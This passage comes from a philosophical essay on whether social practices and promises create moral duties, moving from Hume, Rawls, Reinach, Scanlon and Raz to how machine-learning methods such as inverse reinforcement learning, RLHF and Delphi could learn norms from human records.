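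Respecting what people do with their own lives is also different from complying with their plans for everyone else's. If Valentini is committed to painting every Saturday, her friends should not keep interrupting her. If she is committed to *everyone* painting on Saturdays, it is hard to see why respect for her would require her friends to paint. Norms always involve commitments about what other people do too. Valentini could say that painting every week would be too great a burden on her friends, but they do not seem to owe her even a single brushstroke.

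The agency-respect principle might still explain some duties that the other principles do not, such as the visitor's duty at the temple. Valentini does not claim that it explains all of them. Wang's (2024) review of her book, *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, makes clear that Valentini accepts that some norms bind people because of the merits of what they require. Her principle is supposed to be the only one that gives a norm moral force independently of its content.

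### The principles applied to four practices

The table shows whether each principle would give a person a moral duty to do what the practice requires.

| Principle | Queuing for a bus | Paying tax in a reasonably just state | Answering a challenge in 1829 | Returning a fugitive slave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play, in Rawls's version | Yes | Only for people who have accepted the benefits | No | No |
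| Legitimate expectations | Yes, if others expect it | Yes, but weakly for a known evader | No | No |
| Coordination | Yes, if the bus is likely to fill up | Yes, though one payment hardly matters | No | No |
| Consent | Rarely | Only for people who really consented | No | No |
| Agency-respect | Yes | Yes, if people's support is authentic | No | No |

The principles disagree about the first two practices. Suppose a visitor to Britain walks past three people at a bus stop and boards a nearly empty bus before them. They still get seats and lose no time, so coordination gave him no reason to wait. Valentini would say he still ought to have waited, out of respect for their commitment to queuing. A defender of the deflationary view can agree that he was rude, but explain this by the annoyance or insult he could have foreseen.

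The agency-respect principle gives a worse answer than fair play if nearly everyone resents a just tax and pays only for fear of a fine. People may then have no authentic commitment to the tax that an evader could fail to respect, so Valentini's principle gives him little or no reason to pay. But if he goes to a hospital that these taxpayers fund, he accepts a benefit from them, and fair play explains why he wrongs them by not contributing. Valentini can accept this explanation, because she does not deny that considerations like fairness often create duties. Still, the case suggests that for taxes, what people do under the rule matters more than their support for it.

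Whether fair play could make duelling binding depends on which version of the principle we use. Winchilsea enjoyed the standing of a gentleman, which other men upheld by risking their lives in duels. Hart's version seems to give those men a claim that he should run the same risk. Rawls's does not, because it applies only to just schemes. Whichever version we use, Winchilsea probably owed Wellington an apology if he had accused him of deceit without good grounds. But he would have owed it before the challenge, and even if nobody had ever fought a duel.

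All five principles give the right answer about fugitives, but only because each contains a moral condition, for example that the scheme must be just, the expectation legitimate or the commitment permissible. Without those conditions, the principles would support the slaveholders, who cooperated under common rules, relied on one another, were deeply committed to the rules and had often agreed to them. So someone who was unsure whether slavery was wrong could not use these principles to find out. They explain why a practice binds people once we know it is acceptable, but we cannot learn whether it is acceptable from a description of the practice.

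### Creating a duty or settling what it requires

Practices create duties in an ordinary sense. Without a practice of queuing, nobody has a duty to stand behind the person who arrived before her. But on the Standard Model, people at a bus stop already ought to treat one another fairly, or with respect, and the practice makes waiting in line a way of doing that.

The practice still matters, because a duty to be fair doesn't determine whether Jones should pay a fifth or a quarter of his income in tax, or in which month. Until a law settles these questions, there is no definite sum for him to owe. Two equally just countries can settle them differently, so their citizens can have different duties under the same moral principle.

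Adams, in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, objects to Valentini's assumption that a specific obligation must rest on a more general one, which he identifies with what Bernard Williams called the "obligation-in, obligation-out principle". On Valentini's approach, we can show that someone ought not to jump a queue in England, or go through a red light on an empty German road, only if we can find a general obligation that covers both. Adams may be right that this is too restrictive. People might owe it to one another to queue simply because it is good not to have to fight for a place on the bus. But that premise is also evaluative, so dropping the requirement for a prior obligation would not by itself let us derive an "ought" from an "is".

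The demand for a prior duty also has to end at some point. If Jones ought to pay his taxes because he ought to be fair, the Standard Model requires another duty to explain why he ought to be fair. Eventually, some duty must either have no explanation or have one of a different kind. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* suggests that explaining a moral principle may work differently from explaining a particular moral fact, such as the fact that someone acted wrongly in lying about where he was last night. So a basic duty of fairness could have a constitutive explanation even if Jones's duty to pay a certain tax does not.

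Whether any obligation could rest entirely on convention remains disputed. Monti's *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?* treats the possibility as a puzzle and presents an argument against it. For the practices in the table, the facts about the practice seem to settle what a prior duty or value requires, without supplying its moral force. They can turn a general duty of fairness into a duty to pay a particular sum by a particular date, but the rule about fugitives created no moral duty to obey it, however many people accepted it.

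## Whether promises bind without a practice

Searle's derivation assumes that Jones's duty to pay comes from an institution of promising. If Jones would have the same duty without that institution, the rules of promising do not explain it, and the derivation starts from the wrong facts. Scanlon (1998) describes the two main positions in *Promising*. Many philosophers explain the duty to keep a promise by a duty to follow the rules of a social practice, either because the practice is useful or because fairness requires it. Others hold that someone who breaks a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations he disappoints.

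### Hume's two farmers

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that a man who knew nothing of society could not make a promise, even to someone who could read his thoughts. If promising were natural, some act of the mind would have to accompany the words "I promise" and produce the obligation. Hume looks for this act by elimination:

- It is not a resolution to do the thing, because a resolution alone never obliges anyone.
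- It is not a desire to do it, because people can bind themselves to do things they openly dislike.
- It is not willing the action, because a promise concerns the future and the will affects only present actions.
- That leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume thinks is absurd. Since he bases obligations on feelings, a new obligation requires a new feeling, and nobody can produce a feeling just by willing it.

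He adds that even if there were such an act of the mind, it would not naturally oblige anyone. He thinks a natural duty needs a natural motive besides the sense of duty. A father ought to care for his children, but he is also inclined to do so. People have no natural inclination to keep promises apart from their sense of duty.

Hume concludes that people invented promising because they needed it. In his example, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither cares about the other or trusts him to return the favour, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. They lack a form of words by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks his word. Once people have such words, self-interest gives them a reason to keep their promises. A moral feeling comes later, which Hume attributes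 to public interest, education and "the artifices of politicians".

Hume's best evidence is the untidy set of rules about which promises count. A promise binds a man who secretly means not to perform, but not one who is obviously joking. A badly wounded man who promises a surgeon money has to pay, whereas a man who promises money to a robber does not, although both act out of fear. Hume thinks these rules make no sense if an act of will creates the obligation, but do make sense if people designed promising for their own convenience, since we all benefit when surgeons can rely on being paid. The robber example is not decisive, because someone who rejects Hume's theory can say that nobody acquires a right by threatening people.

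Liberman reads Hume as saying that we have reason to keep promises because breaking them is bad for us and our reputations. That would not explain why it is wrong to break a promise when nobody will find out. Hume's informed spectator disapproves of secret breaches too, so an account based on his disapproval covers these cases. The spectator has to be informed because education can also instill disapproval that creates no obligation. In 1829 it taught gentlemen to despise a man who refused a challenge to a duel, but that feeling did not oblige anyone to fight. But if Pigden is right that even an informed spectator's disapproval does not by definition entail an obligation, then Hume, like Searle, has no analytic truth that links the facts to the duty.

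The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) classifies Hume as a conventionalist about what promises are but not about why they bind. On his theory, promises could not exist without the convention, but they bind us through moral feelings, as all obligations do.

### Rawls on the practice and the act

Rawls wrote "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) partly to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right act depends on what has the best results. Critics had said that a utilitarian would have to break a promise whenever doing so produced slightly more good. Rawls replied that justifying a practice is different from justifying an act within it. The benefits of promising justify having the practice, but if someone asks Jones why he paid Smith, the right answer is that he had promised to. The practice exists so that people can give up the freedom to decide each case by its consequences.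 Similarly, a baseball player who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this once seems not to understand the game.

This explains why the practice does not allow the excuse "it would have done slightly more good", but not why Jones should care what the practice allows. Godwin understood that promisers are not supposed to recalculate, but thought they should anyway. Murphy (2025), who is himself a conventionalist, argues in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* that a practice's benefits do not in themselves turn its rules into moral rules, even if they give us reason to welcome and support the practice, and perhaps to criticise people who break its rules.

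In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls connected the rules of promising to morality through his principle of fair play. He derived from it a principle that people must keep "bona fide" promises, meaning those made under a *just* practice.

Many philosophers object that this view misidentifies whom Jones wrongs. If he wrongs Smith by taking unfair advantage of a practice, he seems also to wrong everyone else who upholds it. Van Roojen points out in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that other people may criticise Jones, but only Smith can forgive him, and Jones owes Smith the apology. Murphy accepts that a conventionalist has to deny that the duty is really owed to the promisee, the person who receives the promise. He compares someone who breaks a promise to a soldier who disobeys an order, which is wrong but does not wrong the officer.

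That is a large concession, and *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) tries to avoid it with a "cooperative conventionalism" that does not rest on fair play. It emphasises the attitude people express towards each other, which can affect the relationship between promiser and promisee. The effect is greater when the relationship is more meaningful. Murphy's own explanation is that most broken promises also harm someone who relied on them, and harming a person does wrong that person in particular.

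### Reinach's claim and obligation

All of Hume's candidates for the act of promising are things a person can do alone. Smith (1990), in *Towards a History of Speech Act Theory*, describes how the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid separated such "solitary acts" from "social acts" like promising and commanding. Unlike a decision, a promise has to be expressed to someone else, who must understand what is being promised. If Reid was right, Hume's failure to find a mental act that amounts to promising does not show that people invented promising.

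The German philosopher Adolf Reinach developed the same idea in 1913, almost certainly without knowing Reid's work. He held that a promise, by its nature, gives the promisee a claim and the promiser an obligation. Both last until the promiser performs or the promisee gives up the claim. No legislature or custom has to establish this, and Reinach thought we can know it without observing how people behave, though he did not regard it as a definition of the word "promise".

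Reinach describes promising well, including the promisee's special position, which causes trouble for Rawls. But Hume asked how saying something could create an obligation, and Reinach's answer is that promising is the kind of act that does. A follower of Hume can accept this as a description of promises *within* the practice. Reinach also distinguished the obligation created by a promise from a moral duty, so even if his theory is true, it doesn't by itself show that Jones morally ought to pay.

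### The spear and the boomerang

T. M. Scanlon tried to explain the duty to keep promises without relying on a practice or on the nature of promising. In his best-known example, two strangers stand on opposite banks of a river. The first has thrown his spear across it, and the second's boomerang has landed on the first's side. The first leads the second to believe that he will return the boomerang if he gets his spear back. The second throws the spear over, and the first takes it and walks off without returning the boomerang. Scanlon thinks the first has wronged the second in the way a promise-breaker does, although the two share no practice of making agreements.

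His explanation is Principle F, the Principle of Fidelity to which Bratman appeals, and van Roojen gives it in full. Person A must do X, unless B consents to A's not doing it or A has some special justification, if these conditions hold:

1. A deliberately gets B to expect that A will do X unless B releases A.
2. A knows that B wants this assurance.
3. A is trying to provide the assurance and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
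4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

The principle doesn't mention promises. Scanlon sees promising as one way of giving an assurance, in which both people understand that Principle F will apply. Principle F also easily explains why Jones owes the money to Smith in particular, since Smith is the person he assured.

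The spear example supports less than Scanlon needs, because the second man has already given something up. Murphy discusses a case with the same feature, from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A man on a cliff lowers a rope to a woman on the beach who is about to be caught by the tide, and she waits for it instead of running to a path. If he then drops the rope, he wrongs her terribly, but only because she relied on him. A principle about causing harm explains this without any appeal to assurance.

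We can test Principle F by supposing that the first stranger changes his mind and says so before the other has thrown the spear, when nobody has lost anything. Principle F still requires him to carry out the exchange unless the other man lets him off. We would expect a promise to bind him in this way, but it is much less obvious that a few gestures exchanged across a river would.

### Whether assurance goes in a circle

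In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's account is circular. Applied to Jones and Smith, the argument that van Roojen quotes from them runs as follows:

1. If Principle F is to assure Smith that Jones will pay, it must first oblige Jones to pay.
2. Principle F obliges Jones to pay only if Jones has led Smith to expect payment.
3. Jones has led Smith to expect payment only if Smith is already assured that Jones will pay.
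4. So Smith must already be assured in some other way before Principle F can assure him.

Scanlon had answered an earlier version of this objection, by Anscombe. He compared "I promise to be there at ten o'clock to help you" with "I will be there at ten o'clock to help you. Trust me." In either case, the speaker claims to have an intention and makes it clear that he wants the listener to believe him. He also indicates that he takes seriously the fact that, once the listener is convinced, it would be wrong not to turn up. So the listener can begin by believing in the speaker's intention, and the obligation makes that belief more secure. Hanfling (2008), in *How We Trust One Another*, thinks Scanlon begs the question, because the objection is about whether it would be wrong not to turn up.

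The reply works if Smith already thinks that Jones usually does what he intends. Suppose instead that Smith considers Jones sincere but fickle. Smith then believes that Jones intends to pay, but doesn't believe that he will. Smith wanted a promise because a promise is supposed to hold even when intentions change, yet Principle F binds Jones only if Smith already expects him to pay.

Kolodny and Wallace propose a mixed view. Jones has a duty to do his part in the useful and just practice of promising, so Smith has a reason to expect payment even before Principle F applies. Jones has therefore given Smith an assurance, and Principle F adds a duty that he owes to Smith. This view explains why Smith has a special complaint, but it needs two moral premises.

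Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can do without the practice. In his view, the conditions of Principle F can all become true together, so none has to come first in time. The difficulty is about justification, because Smith's belief that Jones will pay seems to be well supported only if Smith holds it, which makes it look like wishful thinking. Van Roojen argues that a test that rules out the belief on this ground would also rule out other, respectable reasoning, so the test must be too strict.

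He also accuses the practice theorists of a circularity of their own. They say that promises bind because there is a practice of keeping them, but the first people to make promises had no practice to uphold or exploit. Either their promises did not bind them, or something other than a practice made those promises binding. If the promises did not bind them, but they kept them because they thought they were bound, they were mistaken, and the practice grew out of their mistake.

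Hume's farmers offer an answer to this. They can start keeping their word because each wants the other's help next year, without believing they have a moral duty to. Kolodny and Wallace can give this answer less easily, because they define promising as a practice in which people signal that they recognise a moral obligation to keep their word and will keep it for that reason. By that definition, the farmers have some other practice and are not yet making promises.

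More recent writers have mostly tried to change what the promisee has to believe. Abe Roth suggests that Smith accepts the promise by *intending* that Jones pay. People who intend to take a walk normally believe that they will, without needing evidence first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would let Smith form his expectation without the justification that caused the circle. But it is strange to say that Smith can intend what Jones will do. In *Promising by Normative Assurance* (2023), Luca Passi argues that a promiser assures the promisee that the "normative situation" is a certain way, not that he will do something. This fits the fickle Jones better, since Smith can be sure that Jones is bound without being sure that he will pay. But then we need to know what binds Jones.

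Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against Kolodny and Wallace but finds a different fault in his theory, which implies that some people cannot make binding promises when they clearly can. Scanlon's own example of the Profligate Pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more, may be such a case. If the Pal's latest promise produces no expectation, Principle F does not apply to it, and he escapes the obligation because he has been so unreliable. Encarnacion proposes a modified version of the theory.

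### The power to bind oneself

The Profligate Pal is no problem for a theory on which he can bind himself whether or not anyone believes him. Raz defended such a theory from 1972 onwards, using the idea of a "normative power", an ability to change people's rights or duties by acts intended to change them. In a passage quoted in *The Pragmatics of Promise* (1997), he distinguishes exercising this power from merely causing such a change. If I bully someone into promising, I may cause him to have an obligation, but only his promise exercises a normative power.

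Lawyers were already familiar with normative powers. A person who signs a will changes who is entitled to her property, and a dean may have the power to suspend students. Rules confer these powers. Hart explained promising in the same way, and said that a promise has its effect only if rules exist. Raz's innovation was to claim that people can have a normative power without any such rule. On his account, promises bind because it is desirable that people should be able to bind themselves to others, since this lets them cooperate and form relationships that depend on trust.

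Other defenders of the power to promise disagree about what makes it valuable:

- David Owens thinks people have an "authority interest". If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to decide whether you drive me, and Owens claims that people often want such authority for its own sake, even if they don't need it to predict what others will do.
- Shiffrin (2008), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, argues that people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. Suppose a woman gives up her job to follow her partner abroad. Without promises, she would depend on his continuing goodwill, and he could not offer her anything firmer.

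Murphy objects that all this shows at most why it would be good to have the power. Donald Regan had accused Raz of arguing that something is true because it would be good if it were. Raz replied that if people had a duty to give to charity, they would give, and since it is good that they give, we may conclude, other things being equal, that they have the duty. Murphy answers that people give because they *believe* they have a duty, and they can believe this whether or not the duty exists.

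Murphy suspects that Raz was thinking like a legislator. Lawmakers who see that a power would be useful can create it by passing a law, but nobody can pass moral laws. Murphy also argues that the power to promise looks desirable only when we consider society as a whole. He imagines two farmers, Bert and Kurt, who agree on Sunday to work together on Bert's harvest the next day and on Kurt's the day after. That evening, Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and calls off the deal. Bert has lost nothing, and Kurt saves a day's work, so Murphy sees no sense in which binding Kurt would be desirable for them both.

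This example is less convincing than the rest of his argument. On Sunday morning, neither farmer knew whose nephew would turn up, and each may well have wanted the other to be bound. So the power could be good for both of them, even without considering society. But Murphy's main objection still applies, because wanting the power doesn't show that they had it.

Some philosophers avoid this inference by saying that we have the power because of what we are. Gary Watson holds that autonomous people have a say over how others may treat them, and that they exercise it both when they consent and when they promise. Murphy replies that consent and promising are too different for this to explain both. A woman who lets someone into her garden can later tell him to leave, but a promiser cannot release himself. Murphy can imagine autonomous creatures who make free choices and give consent but never bind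 their future selves. He finds Shiffrin's argument about relationships more plausible, but suspects that concern for each other's interests would be enough for those relationships.

### What each view adds to the facts

The views give different answers if everyone agrees to abolish promising after Jones has given Smith his word, or if Smith never believed him.

| View | What connects the promise with a moral duty | Must Jones pay if promising has been abolished? | Must he pay if Smith never believed him? |
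|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | An informed spectator would disapprove if he didn't | Unclear, since the practice no longer does any good | Yes |
| Rawls in 1971 | People ought to do their part in just practices that they have used | Probably not | Probably |
| Reinach | People ought to meet the obligations that promises create | Yes | Yes, if Smith understood the promise |
| Scanlon | Principle F | Yes | No |
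| Raz | People have the power to bind themselves if it is desirable that they have it | Yes | Yes |

Most people would probably say that Jones should pay in both cases, which favours Reinach and Raz, but their views do the least to explain why he should.

Scanlon replaces Searle's premise about an institution with a moral one. He starts from facts about what Jones led Smith to expect and uses Principle F to derive a duty from them. Raz's premise, that a power is desirable, is also evaluative, and he also needs the claim that its desirability is enough for it to exist. Rawls keeps the institution but adds a moral principle to it. Only Hume tries to derive the duty from facts about institutions and feelings, and he succeeds only if obligation consists in what an informed spectator would feel.

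Woods, in *The Normative Force of Promising*, tries to argue without a moral premise. He claims that the practice of promising makes people who break their promises liable to blame, that people want to avoid blame, and that together these facts give Jones a reason to pay. But Woods still assumes that people have reason to do what serves their desires, and a Jones who didn't mind being blamed would not have this reason to pay.

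Even if Scanlon, Raz or Shiffrin is right, institutions still matter to an earlier step in Searle's argument. Shiffrin accepts that conventions determine which words, gestures or silences create a commitment. The conventions of English would then explain why Jones's words were a promise to pay five dollars, but not why he has to keep it.

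## What a machine can learn from records of human practices

Engineers who want a machine to treat promises properly can give it records of what people promised, what they did afterwards, and what others said about it, without first choosing between Scanlon and Raz. The simplest use of these records is imitation, in which the machine learns to do what people did in similar situations. But it then copies people's mistakes too, and has little guidance in new situations. Researchers have therefore tried to infer something more general, such as the goals behind people's choices or the rules they enforce. This requires assumptions that the records do not contain.

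### Goals inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from a record of someone's behaviour. The function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. A machine with an accurate model of the person's goals could pursue them in new places, or more skilfully than the person does.

The method needs an assumption about how people choose. If they always chose what they valued most, one careless slip would refute an otherwise sensible account of what they want. Researchers usually assume instead that people choose well but with some random noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

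P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

Here P(*c*) is the probability that the person chooses *c*, E[U(*c*)] is the value she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose that paying Smith is worth 1 to Jones and keeping the money is worth 0. If β is 0, Jones chooses at random and pays half the time. If β is 2, he pays 88% of the time, and if β is 5, he pays 99% of the time. The learner searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

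Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are often systematic. If Jones delivers work late because he always underestimates how long it will take, a learner that allows only for random errors will infer that he doesn't care much about deadlines.

A machine that tried to solve this problem by learning Jones's mistakes together with his goals could not separate the two from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward function R and a "planner" *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy π specifies what he does in every situation, and a planner and reward function fit him if *p*(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function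 into that policy. The proof picks a planner that produces π whatever the goals are. Watching Jones for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what he would do in every situation.

A wrong guess about the reward function could lead to a large loss. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function consistent with the behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

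Scientists also face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a hypothesis. By this measure, three absurd accounts of Jones are about as simple as any account that fits him:

- He has no goals and just behaves as he does.
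- In every situation, his only goal is to do exactly what he does, and he always succeeds.
- In every situation, his only goal is to avoid doing what he does, and he always fails.

On a sensible account, Jones wants to keep his word but is forgetful and too optimistic. The account must also specify how forgetful he is, and about what, so it is probably longer. Every sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length, on which Jones wants to break his word but his planning is perverse enough to produce the same behaviour. So simplicity cannot distinguish someone who values keeping promises from someone who hates keeping them and does so through incompetence.

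These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, but the result about mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

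Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's problem, in which the human reward function takes the place of the "ought". This conflates finding out what someone wants with finding out what he ought to do. What Jones wants is a fact about Jones, even if his behaviour doesn't reveal it. A learner could discover that he wants to keep his promises without discovering whether he ought to.

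### Comparisons between two answers

Developers of language models often ask people for their preferences directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then fit a score *r* to each answer, usually with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

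This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β set to 1. If annotators prefer A to B three times out of four, A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores predict which answers annotators like these would choose, and the developers train the model to give answers that score highly.

A choice between two answers reveals little about the reasons for it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that the same choice might express a deep moral conviction, a whim, conformity, a misreading of the answers, or an attempt to influence the system. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, similarly note that when people put their careers before their relationships, their choices look the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

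Economists have proposed ignoring choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that this requires a view about which influences distort a choice, and we can't get that view from the choices themselves. Even deciding which options to compare takes some understanding of values. To find out whether someone values integrity, we might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but we would think of that question only if we already knew roughly what integrity involves.

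The assumption that people's values fit on a single scale is a psychological claim that may be false, not just a way of organizing the data. Spizzirri calls it a normative commitment in disguise, but developers make that commitment only when they decide that a machine should do whatever scores highest.

Constitutional AI makes that commitment more openly. Developers write down principles, and a model judges which answers follow them better. The developers start with an "ought", so they do not need to derive one from the data. Spizzirri notes that the training signal is still descriptive, because it records only whether an answer matches the instruction.

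### Predicting moral verdicts

Another method is to collect moral verdicts and train a model to predict them. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released to the public in 2021. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe combining existing datasets into 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online.

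Delphi's verdicts changed with context. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 92.8% of the examples that Jiang and colleagues had held back from training. GPT-4, now several generations old, matched them on 79.5% without special training.

The method assumes that people would judge new cases much as they judged the recorded ones. In Delphi's case, it also treats very different kinds of judgement as one kind. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included conventions, citing psychologists who reject Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) give examples of the results in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad",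 and its verdict on drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", both during pregnancy and as a Mormon. Foot would have given the two uses of "shouldn't" different subscripts, since the first belongs to health and the second to a religious code.

Other verdicts were odd. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi treated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

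Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on statements that members of 213 groups have each of 38 human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements, but only 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". They count every rejection as an error because they assume that everyone should have all these rights, a standard they take from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than from the annotators. But "people from North Korea have the right to own property" can also be read as a report about North Korean law, and that report might be false even if the moral claim is true. Some of the drop in rejections may therefore reflect the difference between the rights a practice grants people and the rights they ought to have.

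Talat and colleagues argue that we could learn no more from a perfect system of this kind than from polling the same population at the same time. Averaging people's guesses about the weight of an ox works because the ox has a true weight, but an average of moral opinions may just reproduce a prejudice, such as the hostility to Roma common in parts of Europe. Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's morality, because the output "It's wrong" is itself a moral judgement.

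Jiang and colleagues answer that they set out to predict verdicts and do not necessarily endorse those in their dataset. Both sides are partly right. "It's wrong" is a moral judgement, but Delphi's training supports only the claim that people like its annotators would call the act wrong. Reading the judgement as a report of what those people would say is like treating Smith's demand for his money as the anthropologist's report.

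### How well current models predict people's judgements

General-purpose language models now predict many such judgements without Delphi's special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that these models estimated what a group considers appropriate more accurately than nearly all of its members. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), several models matched the majority verdict of human annotators on more than 90% of commonsense morality cases. Across all types of case, the annotators agreed with one another on about 88% of verdicts.

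However, *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also compared the moral grounds that models and people gave, and these differed more than their verdicts did. Different grounds can lead to different verdicts in new cases. Suppose two judges agree that Jones should pay Smith, one because Jones promised and the other because Smith is poor. They will disagree once Smith is no longer poor.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a nationally representative human sample, using Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models weighted these concerns differently from people, and more capable models differed more.

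Models do worse on differences between people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 everyday behaviours in each of 10 situations. It finds that models make societies look more alike than they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models mostly favour the same options as people, but they choose those options almost every time, while people are more divided. The models' answers also depend on the language of the question.

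Some of the apparent agreement may come from the tests themselves. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a 2025 paper by Khan and others which found that survey-based measures of models' cultural values were unstable and did not generalise reliably.

### Learning from sanctions, roles and institutions

Preferences and isolated verdicts don't show people using a rule to criticise one another, which Hart considered essential to social rules. Edelman and colleagues object that preference rankings cannot represent shared norms. If one group puts free speech first and another puts moderation first, the rankings show only a difference in taste, although each group thinks it has reasons the other should accept.

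A norm learner tries to infer the rules that a group enforces from records of complaints, fines and exclusions, and from texts such as job descriptions and statutes. It has to assume that people usually sanction someone for breaking a shared rule, not because they dislike him. Its output is a practice-relative ought, for example that people in this group must return what they borrow.

Current language models misjudge how people enforce rules. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared people's expectations of how observers respond to a violation with the predictions of several models. People mostly expected restraint, while the models predicted more punishment and intervention. Open-source models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%, and closed-source models overestimated contempt towards strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18%. This may be because people write about confrontations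 more often than about the times they said nothing. If so, a system that learns norms from written records could make a similar mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This approach can preserve differences between roles that averaging their norms would hide. In Li's example, nurses may be trained to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus more on accurate diagnosis. But the records describe humans in these roles, and people may expect something else from a machine.

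*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Participants considered the same division the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but overall they rated the model's choices as less appropriate than a person's. A learner trained only on records of human players would not have predicted the lower ratings.

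Some new roles may not have a norm yet. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system doesn't know it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not settled on one. Better data can reduce the uncertainty, but people have to resolve the indeterminacy by deciding on a standard. A system that reports a norm before they do has probably taken it from a different practice.

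### A thousand promises

An invented record of 1,000 promises illustrates what the different learners would conclude. People kept 930 of the promises and broke 70. Others criticised 60 of the breaches, and nobody criticised anyone for keeping a promise.

A machine that imitates people learns that they keep 93% of their promises. It will break 7 promises in 100 if it copies this frequency, and none if it always does the most common thing. Either way, it has not learned that breaking a promise is wrong.

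Inverse reinforcement learning takes the same figures and adds the noisy-choice formula. Treating all the promises as choices of the same kind, it infers that:

β · (U(keep) − U(break)) = ln(930/70) ≈ 2.59

If β is 1, keeping a promise is worth 2.59 more to these people than breaking it. If we allow β to be −1, meaning they tend to choose what they value less, breaking it is worth 2.59 more. Both values of β fit the record equally well, so this is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image.

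A verdict predictor learns that a breach draws criticism with a probability of 60/70, or about 86%. If it returns only the most likely verdict, it will classify every breach as wrong, and its answers will not reflect the ten breaches that nobody criticised.

The norm learner estimates whether the group has a rule. Suppose people would criticise 85% of breaches if there were such a rule and 5% if there were not, perhaps because of a bad mood. Each criticised breach then favours the rule by 0.85/0.05, or 17 to 1, and each uncriticised breach counts against it by 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3 to 1. If the responses are independent, the record of 60 criticised and 10 uncriticised breaches favours the rule by 17⁶⁰/6.3¹⁰, which is more than 10⁶⁵ to 1. If a single neighbour made all 60 criticisms, the responses are not independent, and the evidence is far weaker.

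| Learner | What it adds to the record | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Future promises will be like these | These people keep a promise with probability 93% |
| Goal learner | People tend to choose what they value more | These people value keeping promises more than breaking them |
| Verdict predictor | Future critics will be like these | These people criticise a breach with probability 86% |
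| Norm learner | Criticism is a sign of a shared rule | This group has a rule that people must keep their promises |

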